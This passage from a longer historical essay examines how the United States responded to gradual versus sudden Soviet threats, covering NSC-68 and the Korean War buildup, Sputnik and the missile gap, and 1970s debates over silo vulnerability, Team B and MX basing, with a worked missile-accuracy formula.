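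Truman responded in two steps, the cheaper one first. On January 31, 1950, he ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to go ahead with work on the hydrogen bomb, which would be far more powerful than the bombs of 1945. The commission's scientific advisers had recommended against a crash program. He also ordered a review of American strategy, and in April officials from the State and Defense Departments gave him a long secret paper known as NSC-68.

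NSC-68 described a gradual threat and estimated when it would become critical. It projected that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 atomic bombs in mid-1950, 25 to 45 a year later and 200 by mid-1954, when it might be able to cripple the United States in a surprise attack. The paper called for a rapid and very expensive buildup before that date but left out the cost. The near-term estimates look like threat inflation, which means overstating a danger relative to the evidence. Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not build them in quantity until 1953.

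None of this raised the budget before the summer. Defense Secretary James Forrestal had asked for about $18 billion for fiscal 1950 and received $13.3 billion, according to Time's *Background For War*. In January 1950, more than three months after announcing the Soviet test, Truman asked Congress for about $13.5 billion for fiscal 1951. In May, after receiving NSC-68, he told reporters that the next defense budget would be smaller.

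North Korea invaded South Korea on June 25. By the end of September Congress had voted $25 billion for the armed forces for fiscal 1951, almost twice the original plan. China then entered the war on a large scale, and on December 1 Truman asked Congress for another $16.8 billion (Truman Library 1950). He signed the resulting law on January 6, 1951. The historian John Lewis Gaddis calculates in *Strategies of Containment* (1982) that the total had reached $48.2 billion by the end of the fiscal year, more than three and a half times Truman's first request. Spending lagged behind, rising from 5.0 percent of GDP in fiscal 1950 to 7.3 percent in 1951, 13.2 percent in 1952 and 14.1 percent in 1953. Sharp counts this buildup as a punctuation.

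Much of the money was for a broader military buildup rather than the war in Korea. Truman asked for funds to fight there and to prepare for action "in other parts of the world". He wanted about $9 billion of the new sum for major weapons and the factories to make them, and he warned Congress to expect a long period of tension. He separately requested just over $1 billion to expand production of material for atomic bombs, which had no obvious use against the North Korean army. Truman stressed that this was not a war budget, because a war budget would cost far more. Spending stayed high after the fighting stopped in 1953. In fiscal 1960 defense still took 9.3 percent of GDP, nearly twice its share before the war.

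### Did the buildup need the war?

In *The Impact of the Korean War on the Cold War* (1980), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the war led to the high defense budgets of the Cold War. He considered American policy before June 1950 incoherent because the United States had promised to defend Western Europe but would not pay for the forces to do it. He thought American leaders could have lived with that gap for a long time. Neither the Soviet bomb nor the Communist victory in China, which came a few days after Truman announced the Soviet test, had led them to close it, and Jervis saw no other event coming that could have. He concluded that the high budgets were far from inevitable and that a different decision in Moscow or Pyongyang might have prevented them.

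Benjamin Fordham, also a political scientist, disagrees about the order of events. *Building the Cold War Consensus* (1998) argues that the Truman administration had committed itself to rearmament in the spring of 1950, for reasons that had much to do with domestic politics and the economic interests behind each party. The war then gave the administration a chance to get its program through Congress. If he is right, officials had already accepted the need for a large buildup in response to a slow threat, and the shock affected the timing and the votes.

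The two accounts differ most over what counts as a decision. Before June, Truman had ordered work on a new weapon and commissioned a strategy, but neither required Congress to appropriate tens of billions of dollars. He did not formally approve NSC-68 until the end of September, after the invasion. His budget request and his remark to reporters in May also count against Fordham's account, though a president may say such things in public while his staff plan something else. Jervis has the better case on the size of the buildup, because a Congress that had held defense to $13 billion was very unlikely to vote $48 billion without a war.

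Fordham's account better explains what the buildup contained. Money for atomic production and for forces outside Korea followed the priorities that officials had set out in NSC-68 in April. The war alone would explain only a budget for Korea, and spending should then have fallen most of the way back after 1953. In Kingdon's terms, officials had a solution ready when the policy window opened. Without NSC-68, Congress might still have voted a great deal of money in 1950, but that money could have gone to a temporary army.

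The Soviet test alone had not raised the American defense budget, but it may have helped cause the war that did. Burr writes that the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion plan, and cites the historian Evgueni Bajanov, who found that Stalin had grown more confident of the Communist bloc's strength. A government that feels safer behind its new weapons takes more risks. Stalin had other reasons for confidence, including the Communist victory in China, so it is uncertain how much the bomb influenced his decision.

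## Sputnik and the American response

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and announced it about two hours after it reached orbit. Americans could hear its signal on the radio. PBS's *Sputnik's Impact on America* includes a writer's memory of hearing it on network radio within hours and picking it up on a shortwave set before the weekend was over. By contrast, Americans had learned of the first Soviet atomic bomb, in 1949, from their own president, more than three weeks after the test.

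Sputnik was a focusing event by Birkland's criteria, though an unusual one. It was rare, since nobody had launched a satellite before. The satellite itself was harmless, weighing less than 200 pounds and doing little except transmit beeps. But a rocket that could put it into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour, and there was no defense against that. The criterion that harm be concentrated in one area fits less well, because this threat covered the whole country. Officials and the public learned of the launch at about the same time, but officials had been expecting one. On October 10 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, reminded the National Security Council (1957), where the president and his senior advisers discussed defense, that intelligence agencies had thought a Soviet satellite possible at any time after November 1957.

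On August 26, the Soviet Union had announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, which can carry a warhead from one continent to another. The missile was more dangerous than Sputnik, but its announcement caused much less alarm. Americans had only Moscow's word for the missile, while the satellite passed over their houses. The government learned fairly little from Sputnik, although Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told the council that Soviet rocketry was more advanced than his department had thought.

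### Missiles before and after the launch

Before Sputnik, the United States had been working urgently on long-range missiles for two years. In 1954 Eisenhower had asked a panel of scientists under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, how to protect the country from surprise attack. In February 1955 the panel recommended top priority for the ICBM. *Memorandum From the Director of the Policy Planning Staff* (Bowie, 1955) quotes a draft order from that August, which described the missile as "a program of the highest priority" to be pursued with "all practicable speed". The final version of September 13 was stronger, placing the ICBM above all other research programs and requiring "maximum urgency", according to a summary of the National Security Council's decisions in the CIA's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) and Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile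 (IRBM) Programs* (1960).

Officials had been following Soviet missile work through radar and the accounts of returning German engineers, and a Soviet hydrogen bomb test in 1953 had made them more anxious. The Killian panel based its recommendation on that scattered evidence, and no event visible to the public prompted this order. This is a clear case of a government responding to a gradual threat, and the response came two years before Sputnik, which usually gets the credit.

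The missile programs had limited money even with top priority. In June 1957 Eisenhower reminded the council that defense spending had to be limited to keep the economy sound. In August he approved savings, under which the Pentagon lowered the priority of Titan, the second of its two ICBMs, and cut most overtime on Thor and Jupiter, two shorter-range missiles that it planned to merge into one. The Pentagon expected no significant delay from these changes.

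The savings did not last long after Sputnik. In October Eisenhower agreed to keep both Thor and Jupiter until one of them had passed its flight tests. On January 24, 1958, he extended the highest priority from research to getting the weapons into service, and the list now included Titan and the Polaris missile submarine. The approved ICBM force rose from 13 squadrons to 20 in December 1958 and to 27 in January 1960, by which time the approved number of Polaris submarines had risen to 12. Sputnik surely hastened the first of these decisions. The later ones are harder to attribute to it, because missiles that test well normally go into production anyway.

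Readiness for a surprise attack also improved, and this change too began before Sputnik. On October 1, 1957, three days before the launch, the Strategic Air Command, which operated the country's long-range bombers, began keeping some of them ready to take off within 15 minutes. By May 1960 about a third of its bombers were on alert.

### New agencies, but no jump in the defense budget

Sputnik's most visible results were outside the missile program. Congress and the administration took four main steps within a year.

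| Date | Measure | Money |
|---|---|---|
| February 1958 | Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), to manage new military research, at first mostly on space | About $520 million to begin with |
| February 1958 | Extra defense funds for missiles, bomber bases and warning radars | About $1.3 billion |
| July 1958 | National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), which opened in October | About $330 million in its first fiscal year |
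| September 1958 | National Defense Education Act: student loans, and money for teaching science, mathematics and languages | Nearly $1 billion over four years |

Several of these measures built on earlier work. NASA took over an aeronautics agency founded in 1915, along with its 8,000 employees. The education law's sponsors, Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, had wanted federal help for students for years, at a time when disputes over racial segregation and church schools blocked most plans for federal aid to education. After Sputnik, they could present student aid as a defense measure. Sputnik had opened a policy window of the kind Kingdon described, and supporters used it to pass what was largely a solution they had prepared for another problem.

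Total defense spending rose only slightly after Sputnik. Outlays were $45.4 billion in fiscal 1957, $46.8 billion in 1958, $49.0 billion in 1959 and $48.1 billion in 1960. The largest annual increase was under 5 percent, and defense was a smaller share of the economy in 1960 than in 1957. Sharp found no punctuation in these years. Spending did shift toward missiles within these totals, as the armed forces shrank from about 2.8 million people to 2.5 million. But total spending rose far less than it had after the invasion of South Korea.

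### Why Eisenhower held back

Eisenhower told reporters on October 9 that the satellite had not raised his concern about national security by "one iota" (The Harvard Crimson, *Satellite Maintains Steady Course*, 1957). In the same session, he described the satellite and the missile as only indirectly related (Eisenhower, *The President's News Conference*, 1957). That description fit the American programs, which used separate rockets, but not the Soviet ones, as Quarles explained to the council the next day.

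In private, Eisenhower took Soviet missiles seriously. His aide Andrew Goodpaster, quoted in Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, recalled that Eisenhower cared about Sputnik because of what it revealed about those missiles, which had been on his mind for three or four years. That earlier worry was part of why he was calm in October 1957.

At the council meeting, one adviser, Arthur Larson, suggested that the United States plan to win the next big contest, perhaps by putting a man in orbit or reaching the moon. Eisenhower replied that the country could not try to outdo the Russians in every branch of science, and that it needed above all a military posture they would respect. He asked everyone there to defend the existing satellite program in front of Congress and the press.

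Coming second even had an advantage. The administration wanted to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit one day, and nobody knew whether countries would accept satellites over their territory. Sputnik crossed almost every country on earth and none protested. According to American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air*, Quarles said the Russians had unintentionally "done us a good turn", and Eisenhower then asked about a reconnaissance satellite.

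The U-2, a spy plane that had been photographing the Soviet Union from high altitude since July 1956, gave Eisenhower another reason for restraint. For several years the Air Force had warned of a "bomber gap". At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 new long-range Bison bombers, and Air Force analysts reasoned that about twice as many must exist. The official estimate in 1956 was that within four or five years the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. But U-2 photographs of bomber bases showed far fewer planes than that forecast implied. CIA economists, who had been studying the numbers painted on the Bisons' tails, worked out that the factory was making them in batches of five, not ten. Some analysts later wondered whether the same planes had flown past the crowd twice. Dulles mentioned the missing bombers at the October 10 meeting,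 so Eisenhower knew when the next alarming forecast arrived that the previous one had been wrong.

U-2s had flown over the Soviet missile test site in August 1957, but their photographs covered too little of the country to rule out launch sites elsewhere. Eisenhower's confidence therefore rested partly on judgment. He could not share the evidence he had without admitting to the flights. At the height of the controversy, he stopped them for sixteen months, in part because of Soviet protests.

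### How alarmed the public was

Opinion polls from the time do not show a panic. The social psychologist Donald Michael presented the fullest collection of them a year after the launch, in International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958). Only half of the people Gallup polled in Washington and Chicago thought Sputnik had damaged American prestige, and 60 percent expected the United States to make the next great advance. In a survey by the Opinion Research Corporation, 13 percent believed the country had fallen dangerously behind the Soviet Union, 36 percent that it was behind but would catch up, and 46 percent that it was at least level. In Minnesota, 65 percent thought the United States could launch its own satellite within 30 days, but it took almost four months.

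Michael concluded that if anyone suffered a trauma, it was Washington. Politicians judged the public mood from the newspapers, which assumed that readers shared their worry. Coverage varied from a rare three-row headline in the *New York Times* to a short article on page three of the *Milwaukee Sentinel*.

Other accounts describe much more alarm. NASA's *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age* compares the effect on public opinion to that of Pearl Harbor. The US Information Agency, in an analysis that a NASA monograph summarizes, reported "near-hysteria" in the United States less than two weeks after the launch. Both descriptions deserve less weight than the polls, because the agency's analysis was informal and historians have often relied on the newspapers whose judgment Michael questioned. Still, the polls were mostly local or asked only a few questions, and opinion may have moved later.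 Roger Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, argues in Scientific American's *Sputnik Moments* that concern fully developed only two months after the first launch. By then the Soviet Union had put a dog into orbit, on November 3, and an American rocket had exploded on its launch pad, on December 6. If he is right, Sputnik had its full effect as a focusing event only after these two further events.

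### Who decided what Sputnik meant

Different groups drew different conclusions from Sputnik. Educators concluded that American schools were too easy, and scientists concluded that research needed more money. Advocates of a larger nuclear force had a particularly strong case ready, because a secret study of the nuclear danger was almost finished when the satellite was launched.

In April 1957, the National Security Council ordered a study of fallout shelters as part of its work on civil defense, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. More than ninety people took part under H. Rowan Gaither, the chairman of the Ford Foundation. They went well beyond shelters, and on November 7 they delivered *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, which became known as the Gaither report. Soviet spending on the armed forces and heavy industry already equaled American spending, by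 the figures in the Office of the Historian's *Briefing Note for the 350th NSC Meeting*, although the Soviet economy was less than half the size. The panel worried most about the bomber force. In minutes that ICAAD has published, Killian, by then Eisenhower's science adviser, summarized its warning that in 1959 and 1960, before the United States had many ICBMs of its own, American bombers might be critically vulnerable to a surprise missile attack.

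The panel proposed spending about $44 billion over five years, more than half of it on shelters. That would have added almost a fifth to the annual defense budget. Eisenhower accepted some of the military advice but rejected the shelter program. *Briefing Note for the 353d NSC Meeting* (Cutler, 1958) shows that at the end of January 1958 the council still had to consider whether to strengthen bomber bases against attack.

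The report remained secret until 1973, but its message got out within weeks. On November 27, 1957, a New Zealand newspaper described a report, very probably Gaither's, which implied that the Soviet Union would have working ICBMs by 1960 (The Press' *Atomic Attack Defences* (1957)). Democratic senators demanded the report's release. Time pointed out that their leader, Lyndon Johnson, had been calling for spending restraint that summer and was now preparing to investigate the administration's defense program. Newspaper readers learned that Gaither's experts were frightened but could not examine their reasons.

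The Air Force had its own reasons to encourage them. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Fred Kaplan describes how Senator Stuart Symington came to believe the CIA was hiding Soviet missile tests. His informant was Thomas Lanphier, a former aide who now worked for Convair, which built the Atlas ICBM. In August 1958 Symington brought Lanphier to CIA headquarters to confront Dulles. The agency had detected six ICBM tests, but Lanphier insisted there had been many more. Symington hoped to run for president in 1960, and Convair stood to sell more missiles if the Soviet force was large.

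### The missile gap

The supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap. It began with official forecasts that were far too high. The table gives the number of ICBMs that American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have ready by about mid-1961. The figures from 1960 on include only missiles on launchers.

| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
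| December 1957 | Up to 500 | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | Low end of the range |
| August 1960 | No agreed figure | About 200 | About 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | – | – |
| Later count | 4 | | |

The first figure comes from a 1968 internal review in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), and most of the others come from the documents that Bird and Bird collected. Kaplan dates the forecast of 500 to the end of 1961 or 1962. He argues that when the predicted 500 bombers failed to appear, Air Force analysts kept the number and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". They had assumed from the start that Moscow wanted a force big enough to destroy a long list of American targets, and Sputnik let them keep that assumption.

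By February 1960 the forecast had fallen a long way but was still 35 to 50 times too high. The main difficulty was proving that a program of the predicted size did not exist. A group of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 Soviet missile tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but only 15 had taken place by late August. By April 1960 another group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range itself. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that a program as large as predicted would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who should have been easy to detect. The Air Force replied, correctly, that nobody had photographed most of the country.

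Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made matters worse by claiming in February 1959 that his factories were mass-producing ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted the claim. But the Soviet ICBM, the same rocket that had launched Sputnik, was a poor weapon. It weighed about 500,000 pounds, and crews could not leave its extremely cold fuel in the tanks for long. The CIA later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better missile.

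Each service's estimate of the Soviet ICBM force supported its own case for funding. The Air Force, which would own most of the new American missiles, gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest, and theirs were the most accurate of the three. This doesn't prove that anyone was dishonest, since even honest analysts had so little evidence that they had to rely on assumptions. British analysts made more accurate estimates from much the same intelligence, which suggests that American assumptions caused much of the error.

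Better evidence arrived at the height of the argument. In August 1960 an American reconnaissance satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. The September 1961 estimate gave the small figure, well after John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the gap and won the presidency. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the United States never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union during the controversy.

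### Faster action on the wrong danger

Sputnik made the government move faster. It ended the spending cuts of August 1957, led to the creation of two agencies, and pushed Congress to pass the kind of education law it had long resisted. Without Sputnik, the missile program would have continued, but probably with less money and fewer submarines. Politicians who call for a "Sputnik moment" are thinking of this part of the history.

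The public argument that followed was about which country had more missiles, although the Gaither panel had worried about how many American weapons would survive an attack. In 1957 most American bombers were unprotected on a limited number of bases, and a surprise attack by the bombers the Soviet Union already had might have caught them on the ground. That problem was hard to explain in a front-page story, and no event like Sputnik drew attention to it.

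The threat inflation of these years had some useful results. Warning radars, bombers on alert and Polaris submarines made a first strike less attractive, and they were in place before the Soviet Union built missiles in large numbers. Most had begun under Eisenhower for reasons unrelated to the missile gap, so the false alarm mainly sped them up. The harm is easier to see in the buildup, which Kennedy did not reverse after intelligence officials corrected the estimate in September 1961, about thirteen months after the first satellite photographs. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs in silos and 41 Polaris submarines, and the Soviet Union was building its own silos as fast as it could.

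## Soviet missile accuracy and the vulnerability of American silos in the 1970s

In mid-1970 the Soviet Union had 1,371 ICBMs in service, several hundred more than the United States. Six years earlier, American intelligence had predicted it would have between 400 and 700. In a chapter of the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff writes that the agencies exaggerated the Soviet force during the missile gap, then repeatedly forecast too few missiles from 1963 to 1968. He thinks the low forecasts made officials more anxious later, and he calls the alarm of the 1970s a "second missile gap", in which people worried about the quality of the missiles rather than their number.

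The number of Soviet ICBMs had stopped growing. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), which uses the papers of a Soviet defense official to reconstruct the force year by year, gives 1,416 modern ICBMs in 1976 and 1,398 in 1983. But new missiles were replacing old ones, and many of the new ones carried several warheads that could each hit a different target, known as MIRVs (multiple independently targeted reentry vehicles). The United States had introduced MIRVs first and had about 2,200 ICBM warheads by the mid-1970s. The Soviet Union introduced them in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year, reaching over 5,000 by 1983.

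The number of Soviet missiles barely changed in those years, but their warheads were becoming more accurate, which satellites could not photograph. Although the threat grew gradually, Americans argued about it in public for years.

### How accuracy destroys silos

A silo can withstand a nuclear explosion unless the warhead lands close to it. The lethal radius, R, is the greatest distance at which the explosion still destroys the silo. It depends on the power of the warhead and the strength of the silo. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable, or CEP, which is the radius of a circle around the target that contains half of all the shots. A smaller CEP means a more accurate missile. *Notes on Firing Theory* gives the standard formula for the chance that one warhead destroys its target:

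P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

The formula assumes that shots scatter around the target in a bell curve, equally in every direction. The chance that a shot lands farther away than a distance r is e^(−r²/2σ²), where σ measures the spread. By definition, this chance is one half when r equals the CEP. Writing σ in terms of the CEP and setting r to the lethal radius R gives 0.5^((R/CEP)²) as the chance that a warhead lands outside the lethal radius and the silo survives.

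Suppose an attacker fires one warhead at each of 1,000 silos. If the CEP equals the lethal radius, about 500 silos survive. If the CEP is half the lethal radius, R/CEP is 2 and its square is 4, so each silo's chance of surviving is 0.5⁴, or one in sixteen, and about 63 survive. The table shows the results for a lethal radius of 300 meters as accuracy improves in equal steps.

| CEP (meters) | Survivors of 1,000, one warhead per silo | Survivors of 1,000, two warheads per silo |
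|---|---|---|
| 600 | 841 | 707 |
| 500 | 779 | 607 |
| 400 | 677 | 459 |
| 300 | 500 | 250 |
| 200 | 210 | 44 |
| 100 | 2 | 0 |

With one warhead aimed at each silo, the defender loses an additional 62 silos from the first 100-meter improvement in accuracy and an additional 290 from the fourth. Because the formula squares the accuracy and uses the result as an exponent, steady improvement reduces the number of surviving silos slowly at first and then very steeply. The decline is steepest when the CEP is about two-thirds of the lethal radius, when fewer than a quarter of the silos survive. A government that waits until the projected losses look serious may therefore have only one or two upgrades left in which to act.

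Accuracy also matters much more than explosive power. A warhead's lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of its yield, so halving the CEP has the same effect as making the warhead about eight times as powerful.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every missile works. If only 85 percent do, as Podvig assumes, one warhead per silo leaves 150 of 1,000 silos standing even with perfect accuracy, and two warheads from separate missiles leave about 23. In 1978 American intelligence projected that by 1988 no more than about 17 silo-based missiles would survive an attack with two warheads each. For that to happen, more than 85 percent of the Soviet missiles would have had to work, and their warheads would have had to almost never miss.

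A second warhead may not reach the silo, because the blast, radiation and debris from the first explosion can destroy the warhead or throw it off course. Planners call this fratricide. Hitting a target in a war also differs from hitting one on a test range. Podvig notes that the Soviet test flights he studied covered about 6,300 kilometers, while the American silos were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometers away.

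A Soviet strike might also have hit empty silos. American satellites and radars would have detected the incoming missiles, and the president could have launched the Minuteman missiles, which made up most of the American ICBM force, before the warheads arrived. Relying on this is dangerous because a false alarm could start a war, but an attacker could not be sure that a president would wait for the warheads to land.

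Most importantly, the formula doesn't account for American submarines and bombers. Because of them, the United States never came close to losing its second-strike capability. In 1983 American missile submarines carried about 5,000 warheads, more than twice as many as American ICBMs did. According to a 1980 intelligence estimate that Podvig quotes, the submarines and bombers could destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy by themselves.

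Paul Nitze, who was among those alarmed and had led the drafting of NSC-68 in 1950, argued that submarines did not solve the problem because their missiles were too inaccurate to hit Soviet silos. If the United States lost its ICBMs, he argued, it could retaliate only against cities, and the Soviet Union would still have enough missiles to destroy American cities. A president might therefore decide not to retaliate. Soviet leaders, knowing this, could take more risks in a crisis without ever firing a missile. The argument depends on a Soviet leader being willing to bet his country on an untried attack with thousands of warheads, and on an American president doing nothing after fallout had killed millions of Americans. That is hard to believe, but nobody could disprove it with a calculation.

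### Team B and the window of vulnerability

In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, asked President Ford to let independent experts challenge the official estimate of Soviet strategic forces. The advisers thought the intelligence agencies had been underestimating Soviet progress. The CIA's director, William Colby, put them off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed the following year. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) describes how three outside panels, together called Team B, studied the same secret data as the government's analysts. The panels covered air defense, missile accuracy and Soviet objectives.

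The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) acknowledged that the organizers had deliberately picked members who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. After twelve weeks or less of work, the panel concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war and were seeking the forces to do it.

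Team B also made a good point about gradual threats. It argued that the agencies judged each Soviet program separately, dismissed each as "of no decisive importance", and so missed the effect of the whole buildup. This is the same mistake as comparing each year only with the last. Team B suggested that the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983.

The Senate committee thought outside review was a good idea and that the two technical panels had helped, but it found that the choice of members for the panel on objectives had determined its conclusions in advance. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to force a bleaker estimate. Details also leaked to the press in what the committee called "garbled and one-sided form". Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with exposing bad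 habits in intelligence work, such as assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Garthoff blames the same assumption for some of the earlier underestimates, so the criticism was fair, but a panel selected for its pessimism could not correct for those habits neutrally.

Nitze had advised the panel on objectives. In November 1976 he, Pipes and others started the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that campaigned for more defense spending. It later campaigned against SALT II, a 1979 treaty with the Soviet Union to limit long-range nuclear weapons. Ronald Reagan joined the committee before he became president.

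New intelligence soon seemed to support them. In October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of its missiles, and analysts concluded that these had already reached the accuracy they had expected in the early or mid-1980s. By the late 1970s a common claim was that the Soviet Union could soon destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs with 210 of its 1,400 missiles, which at ten warheads each would provide two for every American silo. The period between the arrival of those Soviet missiles and that of new American ones became known as the "window of vulnerability". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (1981) reports that former secretary of state Henry Kissinger expected five to seven perilous years.

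Describing the threat as a window gave a slow trend a beginning and an end. In 1950, NSC-68 had similarly named 1954 as the critical year. A politician could ask what the government would do before the window opened, which was much easier to campaign on than a CEP that shrank a little every year.

### Where to put the MX

The main American response was the MX, a new missile with ten accurate warheads. It would give the United States its own means of destroying Soviet silos, which its supporters thought essential. But in an ordinary silo, the MX would be as exposed as the missiles it replaced, and a more tempting target because one Soviet hit could destroy ten warheads.

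The first warnings came ten years before President Carter's decisions on the MX missile. In 1969 Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defense secretary, told Congress that large Soviet missiles with multiple warheads could threaten the Minuteman force. In October 1975 *The U.S. ICBM Force* (Builder, Kephart and Laupa, 1975), a secret study for the Air Force, reviewed the force's future. Carter approved full-scale development of the MX in June 1979. That September he chose to protect it by shuttling 200 missiles secretly among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah.

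The shelters were meant to make the Soviet Union use up its warheads in an attack. Because it would not know which shelters held missiles, it would have to aim at least one warhead at each of the 4,600 shelters, and it had only slightly more warheads than that on all its ICBMs in 1983. But if it added warheads, the United States would have to add shelters, and it was unclear whether the added shelters would cost less than the added warheads. The plan also needed an enormous area of land, and many people who lived there opposed it.

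Reagan had campaigned on the "window of vulnerability", but in October 1981 he canceled the shelters. A year later he proposed "Dense Pack", which would place 100 missiles in very strong silos so close together that incoming warheads would destroy one another. The usual calculations ignored this effect, called fratricide, but it would now be the missiles' main protection. Scientists did not fully understand it. Congress refused to fund production and asked for a report instead. On January 3, 1983, Reagan announced a bipartisan commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser (Reagan Library, 1983).

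In its April 1983 report, the President's Commission on Strategic Forces accepted that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos with only part of its ICBM force, and that fixed silos might not stay reasonably safe beyond the end of the century. But it objected that planners had been trying to make the ICBMs survive "in isolation", although an attacker would have to deal with bombers and submarines at the same time.

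The commission explained this by the timing of an attack. Soviet submarines close to the American coast could hit bomber bases sooner than missiles from the Soviet Union could reach the silos. If Soviet commanders launched everything at once, the bomber bases would be hit more than a quarter of an hour before the silos, and the president could fire the ICBMs in that time, certain that an attack was under way. If they delayed the submarine missiles so that everything arrived together, most of the bombers on alert would already have taken off. The two forces therefore protected each other, even though either might look vulnerable when assessed alone.

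The commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, whose vulnerability had caused the alarm. For the longer term it proposed a small missile with a single warhead, which would be a poor target because an attacker would have to use at least one warhead to destroy just one. Reagan endorsed the plan on April 19, according to the Office of the Historian. Critics objected that the country had spent over $5 billion on the MX and was about to leave it as exposed as the missiles it replaced. The commission replied that the MX would threaten Soviet silos and give Moscow a reason to negotiate, whether or not it could survive an attack.

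The first MX missiles went on alert at the end of 1986, seventeen years after Laird's warning. Congress allowed only 50, and the small missile never entered service. Reagan complained in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on the Recommendations in the Report* that four administrations' proposals, made over more than a decade, had all become caught up in political controversy. Most people in Washington had known about the threat. Most of the delay came from what Jones and his colleagues call decision costs, because every plan that protected the missiles was expensive, unpopular where they would go, or technically doubtful.

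### Iran and Afghanistan

Two shocks in 1979 are often credited with the American buildup of the 1980s. The Iranian revolution drove out the shah, a close American ally, in January, and in November militants took the American embassy staff in Tehran hostage. In late December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Both shocks got enormous attention, and the invasion seemed to confirm what the Committee on the Present Danger had been saying about Soviet ambitions.

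Carter approved the MX missile in June 1979, five months before militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and six months before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, so neither event can explain his decision. He made it partly to win over senators who doubted SALT II. The shah of Iran had already fallen by then. His fall did not affect the safety of American silos, but it made the threat to them harder to measure, because the United States lost the stations in northern Iran from which it had tracked Soviet missile tests.

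The shocks had much more effect on the rest of defense policy. A few days after the invasion, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II, and the Senate never held one. Public support for higher defense spending roughly doubled between 1978 and 1980. Defense spending rose from about 4.5 percent of GDP in fiscal 1979 to about 6 percent in 1986. Carter had promised larger budgets two weeks before the invasion, so some of the increase was likely anyway, but Congress probably would not have paid for so much without the two crises and Reagan's election.

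All this attention and money did not solve the silo problem. The government abandoned the shelter plan less than two years after the invasion and Dense Pack a year later, even as Congress was approving some of the largest peacetime defense budgets in American history. The policy window was open, but officials had not agreed on a solution. In 1950, by contrast, they had already drafted NSC-68 when North Korea invaded.

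### How accurate the missiles were

In 1985 the CIA raised its estimate of the circular error probable (CEP) of the SS-19, one of the two missiles behind the alarm, by more than a third, to about 400 meters, according to Gordon's *CIA Downgrades Estimate of Soviet SS-19*. At that accuracy, even two warheads would have a low chance of destroying a silo. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had seen the same test data and disagreed. Officials who spoke to The New York Times for *U.S. Study Finds a Soviet ICBM Is Less of a Threat* (1985) played down the change because the larger SS-18 still had about 3,000 warheads that they believed accurate enough, three for every Minuteman silo.

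Soviet records suggest that the estimates for the SS-18 were wrong too. The table compares the American estimates with the figures Podvig found.

| Soviet missiles | American estimate of CEP | Soviet figures |
|---|---|---|
| First MIRVed missiles, in service from 1974 | 470 meters, revised to about 400 after Team B | 650–700 meters |
| Improved versions, in service from 1979 | 220–280 meters | 350–430 meters |

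The consensus before Team B was already too pessimistic, and the revision after 1976 moved it further from the truth. Podvig converted the Soviet figures from a different measure of error, so they may be slightly off, but the gap between them and the American estimates is too large for the conversion to explain.

An error of this size matters because the number of surviving silos changes sharply with missile accuracy. In 1981 American intelligence estimated that two Soviet warheads per silo would destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman force. The formula gives about that result with a lethal radius of 300 meters, 85 percent reliability and a CEP of 250 meters, near the middle of the American range. Under those assumptions, 215 of 1,000 silos survive. With a CEP of 400 meters, 526 survive. Underestimating the CEP by 150 meters therefore made an attack that would have left about half the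 silos intact look nearly decisive.

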